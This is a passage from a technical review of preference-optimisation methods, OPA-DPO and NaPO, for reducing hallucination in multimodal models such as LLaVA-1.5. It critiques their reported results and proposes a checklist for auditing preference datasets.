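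Yang and colleagues therefore make the corrected answers more likely before DPO begins. Their method, OPA-DPO (on-policy alignment followed by DPO), has four steps. First, the policy answers 4,800 prompts from RLAIF-V. GPT-4V then receives each answer with the image and a reference answer, rates the errors sentence by sentence and corrects them with as few changes as possible. Next, supervised fine-tuning trains the policy on the corrected and reference answers. Finally, DPO uses these answers as chosen responses and the policy's original answers as rejected ones, with the fine-tuned model as the new reference. This last step also includes a margin term and an image-contrast loss of the kind used in mDPO.

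The results for LLaVA-1.5-7B, in per cent, separate the two kinds of training:

| Training | AMBER Hal | AMBER Cover | Object HalBench CHAIRs |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 34.7 | 51.6 | 55.7 |
| Fine-tuning on corrected and reference answers | 23.2 | 52.8 | 28.0 |
| DPO without that fine-tuning | 22.6 | 48.0 | 23.0 |
| Both | 11.6 | 47.9 | 13.0 |

Fine-tuning and DPO each removed about a third of the faulty AMBER responses on their own, and together they removed two thirds. Adding fine-tuning to DPO barely reduced coverage, so the further drop in errors did not come from mentioning fewer of the annotated objects. Coverage after both stages was still 3.7 points lower than the untrained model's. The model also answered "yes" less often. On POPE's hardest questions, its precision rose from 89.1 to 95.6 per cent, but its accuracy fell from 84.9 to 82.6 per cent.

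The table does not prove that on-policy data caused the improvement. Fine-tuning on accurate answers reduces hallucination by itself, and its effect might add to that of DPO. One could test this by fine-tuning the policy on accurate answers to other prompts before running DPO on the corrected answers. If that worked equally well, it would not matter whether the chosen responses had become on-policy.

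Yang and colleagues also measured the average log-probability per token of 200 heavily revised answers. DPO alone hardly changed it, while the full method clearly raised it. But the fine-tuning stage started with a learning rate of 2 × 10⁻⁵, twenty times that of the DPO stage. DPO may have moved the policy so little because its steps were small rather than because the answers were off-policy.

The off-policy problem should also be mild for a one-word correction. If GPT-4V changes only "white" to "grey" in the policy's own sentence, most of the chosen response is already likely under the policy. The correction is useful because it targets a mistake the policy made, but it depends on GPT-4V detecting the wrong colour, and the published scores do not show how often it did.

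### Reducing the weight of suspect pairs

Some bad pairs will get through any check, including the model judges that Alqahtani and colleagues used to filter rewrites. A training method can keep all the pairs and try to limit the effect of the bad ones. The reweighting by Li and colleagues reduces the influence of pairs whose label can be guessed from the text, while CW-DPO and ACPO weaken the penalty on certain rejected responses. Noise-aware preference optimization (NaPO) gives less weight to pairs whose label conflicts with the preference the model has learned.

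In *Debiasing Multimodal Large Language Models via Noise-Aware Preference Optimization*, Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2025) developed NaPO for data that they knew would contain errors. They had LLaVA-1.5-7B answer the RLAIF-V prompts twice, once with the image masked and once with the text masked. The image-masked answers show what the model generates from language alone, while the text-masked answers tend to include irrelevant details from the image. They paired both kinds, as additional rejected responses, with RLAIF-V's existing chosen responses and called the enlarged dataset RLAIF-V-Bias.

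A guess made without the image can still be correct. If the model guesses that a bear is brown, that guess is a good negative for a photograph of a polar bear but a true answer for one of a brown bear. Zhang and colleagues did not filter out the correct guesses and relied on the loss to reduce their effect.

Let p be the probability that the model gives to the labelled preference, so p = σ(d), with d the difference between the two implicit rewards. The DPO loss is −log p. NaPO replaces it with

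L = (1 − p^q) / q,

where q lies between 0 and 1. As q approaches 0, this becomes the DPO loss. At q = 1, it is 1 − p, which rises only in proportion to the model's disagreement with the label. The slope of the loss with respect to d gives each pair's weight in the update:

DPO weight = 1 − p

NaPO weight = p^q · (1 − p)

| p | DPO weight | NaPO weight with q = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.10 |
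| 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.28 |
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.35 |
| 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.09 |

Every pair starts at p = 0.5. A value of 0.1 means that training, mostly on other pairs, has shifted the model toward the answer this pair marks as rejected. This may happen because the label is wrong. Suppose the fence is grey, but the label marks "white" as the preferred answer, and training has shifted the model toward "grey". NaPO then cuts the pair's weight from 0.90 to 0.28, as intended.

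Now suppose the label correctly prefers "grey" but the model has learned to prefer "white". Again p is 0.1, and NaPO makes the same cut, even though this pair is the most useful for training. The loss depends only on p and q, so it can't distinguish a wrong label from a correct one that is hard for the model.

The effect on a whole dataset depends on which labels are in the majority. Let s be the share of correct labels for a given choice, such as "grey" against "white". The earlier balance point for DPO was log(s / (1 − s)). Setting the two pushes equal under NaPO, with a fixed q, gives

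d = log( s / (1 − s) ) / (1 − q).

At q = 0.5, this doubles the preference that DPO would reach. This helps if 80 per cent of the labels are correct, because d settles at 2.8 instead of 1.4. But if annotators who expect white fences mislabel 80 per cent of the grey ones, d settles at −2.8 instead of −1.4. NaPO therefore suits data with scattered mistakes but can make a shared bias worse.

Zhang and colleagues adjust q during training:

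q = 1 − σ(αψ),

where ψ is the average difference in implicit reward across a batch and α sets the scale. Initially q is 0.5, and it falls as the model learns to separate the pairs, so the loss moves closer to DPO. They based this rule on 100 hand-checked answers, in which the correct guesses generally had smaller reward differences. They also found that differences in length helped to separate good negatives from bad ones among the answers to masked text. For these answers, the estimate of noise therefore partly measures length.

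The full method uses DPO for the original pairs and NaPO for the new ones. It also gives more weight to whichever of the three kinds of pair currently has the largest reward difference. The table shows results for LLaVA-1.5-7B in per cent. The two VLind-Bench scores measure resistance to commonsense bias and to language priors, and higher is better for both.

| Training | VLind-Bench, commonsense | VLind-Bench, language prior | Object HalBench CHAIRs |
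|---|---|---|---|
| DPO on the original pairs | 39.4 | 25.4 | 32.0 |
| NaPO on the original pairs | 48.3 | 22.3 | 26.7 |
| DPO on original and new pairs | 43.4 | 32.2 | 29.0 |
| Full method | 58.9 | 44.0 | 25.7 |
| Full method without changing weights | 50.0 | 38.2 | 27.7 |
| NaPO on all pairs, with changing weights | 21.9 | 21.1 | 36.7 |
| NaPO on all pairs, without changing weights | 54.0 | 47.8 | 27.3 |

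NaPO on the original pairs reduced invented objects nearly as much as the full method did, so the new pairs contributed little to that result. Their main benefit was on VLind-Bench. The method is also fragile. With changing weights, using NaPO for the original pairs as well as the new ones made the model worse than plain DPO on all three measures. Zhang and colleagues leave the cause to future work.

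Other ablations gave mixed results. When only the answers written without images were added, NaPO scored higher than DPO on language priors (36.4 per cent against 29.9) but lower on commonsense (40.4 against 44.7). For NaPO with only the answers written without text, the paper reports a language-prior score of 31.4 per cent in one table and 41.4 in another, although the other three scores are identical. The lower figure supports the paper's claim that answers written without images reduce language priors more, but the higher one contradicts it.

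The untrained 7-billion-parameter model scored 0 on both VLind-Bench measures. Random guessing on yes-or-no questions should score higher, so some of the gain may come from correcting a pattern in how the model answers. For the 13-billion-parameter version, the full method raised the language-prior score only from 21.2 per cent with DPO to 25.1 per cent. Building the data took 24 hours on eight A100 processors, and training took another 7.

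### Auditing a dataset before training

The following audit combines checks from the studies discussed so far. It is not an established protocol, and none of those studies tested the whole procedure.

The dataset builder should first train a text-only classifier to predict which response is the chosen one. The classifier should receive the prompt and both responses in random order, and pairs that share an image should not be split between the training and test sets. Accuracy well above 50 per cent means the wording often reveals the label. The builder should also test simple rules, such as always picking the shorter response, because a small but regular difference in length can be enough to predict the label. Where a text-only rule predicts many labels, the builder can rewrite those pairs in a common style.

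Dataset builders can swap images to test whether a model trained on their data uses the photograph. They train a small reward model on the preference pairs, then test it on pairs of responses that differ in one attribute, such as colour. The model compares each pair twice, first with the original photograph and then with one in which the rejected response is true. If it often fails to reverse its preference, the builders can add both versions of such pairs to the training set, with opposite labels, so that always preferring one colour no longer helps. They should check any edited photographs for traces of editing before using them.

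Human annotators can check a sample of attribute claims to measure errors that object detectors miss. They see the image and one claim at a time, such as "The fence is white", without knowing which response it came from, and mark the claim as true, false or impossible to tell. The sample should include extra cases where the usual answer is wrong, such as grey fences, and error rates for colour, number and material should be reported separately. If 20 of 200 colour claims are false, the estimated error rate is 10 per cent, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of roughly 6 to 14.

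Finally, the builder should calculate these error rates separately for chosen and rejected responses. Suppose 15 per cent of all colour claims in a dataset are false, with equal numbers of claims on each side. If the rates are 5 per cent for chosen responses and 25 per cent for rejected ones, the labels tend to favour true colours. If both rates are 15 per cent, the labels carry little information about colour accuracy. If the chosen responses have the higher rate, the labels favour false colours. The builder should also count the true colours on each side, because a response can avoid false colour claims by leaving colours out.
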